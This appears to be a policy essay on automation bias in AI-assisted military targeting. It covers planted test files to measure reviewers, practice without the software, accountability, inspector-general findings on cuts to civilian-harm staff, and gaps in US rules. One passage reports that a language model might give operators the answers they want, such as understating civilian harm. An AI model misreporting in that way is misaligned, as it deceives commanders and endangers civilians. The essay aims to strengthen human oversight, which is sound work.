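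An analyst who misses a planted false target approves an attack, whereas a screener who misses a fake bomb only lets a harmless bag through, so planted files must be unable to reach a weapon. Each file should carry a hidden marker that every later program checks, and any program that cannot read the marker should reject the file. In case the marker fails, the file's coordinates should be those of an empty military range, even though the analyst sees imagery from a closed case. Someone outside the targeting cell should hold the list of planted files and confirm each day that all of them have been removed.

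The force should tell the analyst whether a file was a test as soon as she decides on it. Otherwise she might approve a doubtful file, assuming that if it is wrong, it is probably a test. The force should also plant files on targets known to be valid, so that she can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It should leave tests out of urgent cases, where a few minutes spent on a false file could lead to deaths.

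Planting errors takes up little of reviewers' time. Suppose ten of the 1,000 recommendations in the earlier ten-reviewer example are wrong. Adding twenty planted errors would raise the share of wrong items from 1% to almost 3% and, at 7.2 minutes each, would use 2.4 of the 120 working hours.

One day would give too little data to judge the unit. If the reviewers caught 12 of the 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. After 30 such days the range would narrow to about 56% to 64%, enough for the commander to see whether the unit's checking was getting worse. Judging any one analyst would take much longer, so a force should be slow to punish someone for a few misses.

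### Practice without the software

Aviation regulators have worried for years that pilots who rely on automation will lose the ability to fly without it. US rules require airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly several manoeuvres by hand, including an instrument departure and arrival. The Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow.

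Evidence about which skills fade is more useful for targeting than the requirement itself. Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft mostly well, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study compared pilots' skills at a single point in time, so it cannot show how much regular practice would have helped.

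Most of an analyst's work is thinking. If her skills fade in the same way, after a year with the software she might still find her way around the imagery but be slower to ask what else a row of lorries could mean. Practice without the software should therefore cover the whole judgement. For example, she could take raw material from a closed case once a month, decide what a building was and who was at risk, and compare her answer with what the force later learned. The monthly interval is a guess, and a force could find a better one by giving some units more practice than others and comparing their test results.

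### Accountability for accuracy

In the flight-simulator experiment that supports asking reviewers for reasons, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also varied what students were accountable for. Some had to justify their overall performance, some the accuracy of their decisions, and others their response time or how well they tracked a moving target. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias.

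A commander who asks each morning how many targets the cell approved holds it accountable for output, as did superiors in Gaza who shouted for more targets. Evidence from students suggests that the commander should instead ask how many of the cell's decisions were right.

Professional pilots responded less to being told they would be accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and telling some of them this had no significant effect. The more careful pilots seemed to be those who already felt accountable for their own performance. The researchers found this only when they went back through the data, and a pilot who feels responsible may be careful for other reasons, so a force can't assume that instilling the feeling would make people more careful. Professionals may already expect to answer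 for their work, so being told again may change little.

Accountability also goes wrong if it covers only one kind of mistake. If an analyst can lose her job over a bad approval but hears nothing about a bad rejection, she will reject more strikes, sound and unsound alike, and the share of approved strikes that are wrong will stay about the same. A commander could count both kinds of mistake by planting test files with known answers among the real ones. In real strikes he often cannot count both, so an analyst can be held accountable only for her reasoning, such as whether she opened the video and noticed how old it was.

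### What forces teach, and what courses cannot fix

Most military education about AI is broader than this. The US Defense Department's 2020 education strategy divided learners into six groups, from AI programme leaders to users of the tools, and its teaching combines online courses, virtual classes and a project. Japan's first defence policy on AI, issued in July 2024, warns of errors and bias and calls for human involvement. A lesson on how a model learns from data may help an analyst see why the model could mistake a busy farm for a rocket store. West Point cadets get such lessons and resisted bad advice better than civilians, but nobody has shown that the lessons were the reason.

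A 2022 Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm led to new training on avoiding mistaken targets. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, lists the results. The Army revived a school for red teams, which challenge a plan by looking for alternatives and taking the enemy's point of view. The revived school taught its first course over six weeks in 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and added it to mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence began teaching a foundation course in fiscal year 2024, and the Joint Staff updated its targeting doctrine in September 2024.

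The inspector general still found that regional and other combatant commands needed clear, standard training on cognitive bias and common standards for positive identification. Most of these commands had not carried out strikes recently, so their staff had little experience. The plan had also told the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. If an analyst writes "probable" to mean 60% and her commander reads it as 90%, her training in calibrated judgement does not help the commander. The inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff had standardised these terms adequately, but the Joint Staff disputed that finding.

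Kahn and colleagues analyse automation bias at three levels: the user, the system's design, and the organisation. A course for analysts cannot change Patriot's doctrine or the orders that officers described in Gaza, because both are organisational factors.

A force can make objecting someone's job, as it does with a red team, so that a junior analyst doesn't have to contradict a commander on her own initiative. This could become a ritual in which the red team objects and the strike goes ahead without anyone considering the objection. A commander can guard against this by recording each objection, his answer to it and what later proved to be true. If no objection ever changes a decision, either the recommendations are excellent or the objections are being ignored. Planting errors in the recommendations would help show which.

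### What the rules require

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it say they should train people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers more than weapons, so it applies to targeting software. But it is not legally binding, and it doesn't specify how much training is enough or how a state would show that the training works.

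The UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons has a narrower focus. Its 2025 working draft described weapons that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. A program that proposes a target and waits for a person to approve it falls outside that description, even if the person approves every proposal.

US policy has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways pointed this out in *AI Decision Support Systems* in 2026, after the United States had used such software in Iran. They attribute the omission to a flawed assumption that these systems preserve human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force. The general law of war still applies, so the gap is in specific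 duties to test the software, train its users and record what they did.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named individual to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. They also want auditable logs, legal reviews of the software, and training on its failure modes for operators, commanders and technical staff. One such failure is a language model giving operators the answers they want, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians. Experiments have found this behaviour in language models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the military version as plausible and cite no case of it.

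They demand that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. In the ten-reviewer example, reviewing each target four times would take 480 hours instead of 120, and reviewers who all see the same recommendation would repeat many of each other's mistakes. Requiring one independent check would probably catch more errors with less work.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress provided for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Commanders could use the framework to learn how often the software is wrong, but not how often their analysts notice the errors.

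### Who is left to object

According to the same inspector general's report, dated 13 May 2026, the department had mostly completed seven of the 2022 plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed cutting the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had stopped anyway. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, and many of the specialists the plan had put in place had left or moved to other work. The Army had stopped paying for a civilian-harm database and for the red-team instructors. The department finished the plan's last year without fully completing any objective.

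Some of the problems began before 2025. Hiring was slow, and the committee took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each task. The Joint Staff disputed several of the criticisms and said that components were still meeting their legal obligations. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence.

The staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to a separate report obtained by The Intercept (2026), and two defence officials said it was still nine in July 2026. The centre had supplied expertise so that commands did not each need their own. A command that depended on the centre may therefore have nobody to ask. An official at one command told the inspector general that the command had already shed most of its own specialists by March 2025.

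The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, which could help nine people do more. But if an assessor relies on software that uses the same records as the software that proposed the target, an old entry could cause errors in both the choice of target and the assessment of whether the strike harmed civilians.

Legal advisers still take part in targeting and can object that a strike is unlawful, but they depend on others to discover, for example, that a building has become a school. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's Pentagon had fired the military's top lawyers. No published evidence shows that lower-ranking lawyers have objected less since the firings. But a junior lawyer who has watched senior lawyers lose their jobs might reasonably wonder what would happen to her if she objected, and a force that wants objections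 would need to give her protection she trusts.

The inspector general said the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations* treats this as a finding that the department is breaking the law, which is a stronger claim than the inspector general made. The policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that the cuts had left the department unable to comply.

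The review examined staffing and policy, so it cannot show that the cuts caused any particular death. But Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that losing these people increases the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They also noted that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and takes up staff time dealing with the consequences, so even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to keep these people.

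### The military case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want fast decisions. A launcher may fire or drive away while an analyst looks for a second source. A side that takes an hour to decide may lose soldiers to one that takes ten minutes. Delay can also make a strike less careful, because a road that was empty in a noon image may have people on it by six. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want tighter rules, describe a case in which software helps with both speed and care. A target is about to move, and the system quickly finds an alternative weapon, warns that its blast radius is larger and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and his lawyer might otherwise have had to guess, but can now weigh the larger blast against the chance that the target escapes.

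Many of the measures the research supports take no time during a strike. Analysts can practise on the software's mistakes, learn about automation bias and work through cases unaided before a war starts. Independent review does take time, but a force can provide that time by adding people. At 300 targets a day, the lower end of the later US pace in Iran, half an hour of review for each target takes 150 working hours, or about 13 people on twelve-hour shifts. An independent second reading of one target in five would bring the total to 15 people.

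If Maven saves even a small part of the staff that the Army's comparison suggests, a force could free up 15 posts for reviewers. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding the posts. Officials from 14 parts of the US Defense Department told its Inspector General that they had struggled to hire and train people for civilian-harm work, even when they had the money.
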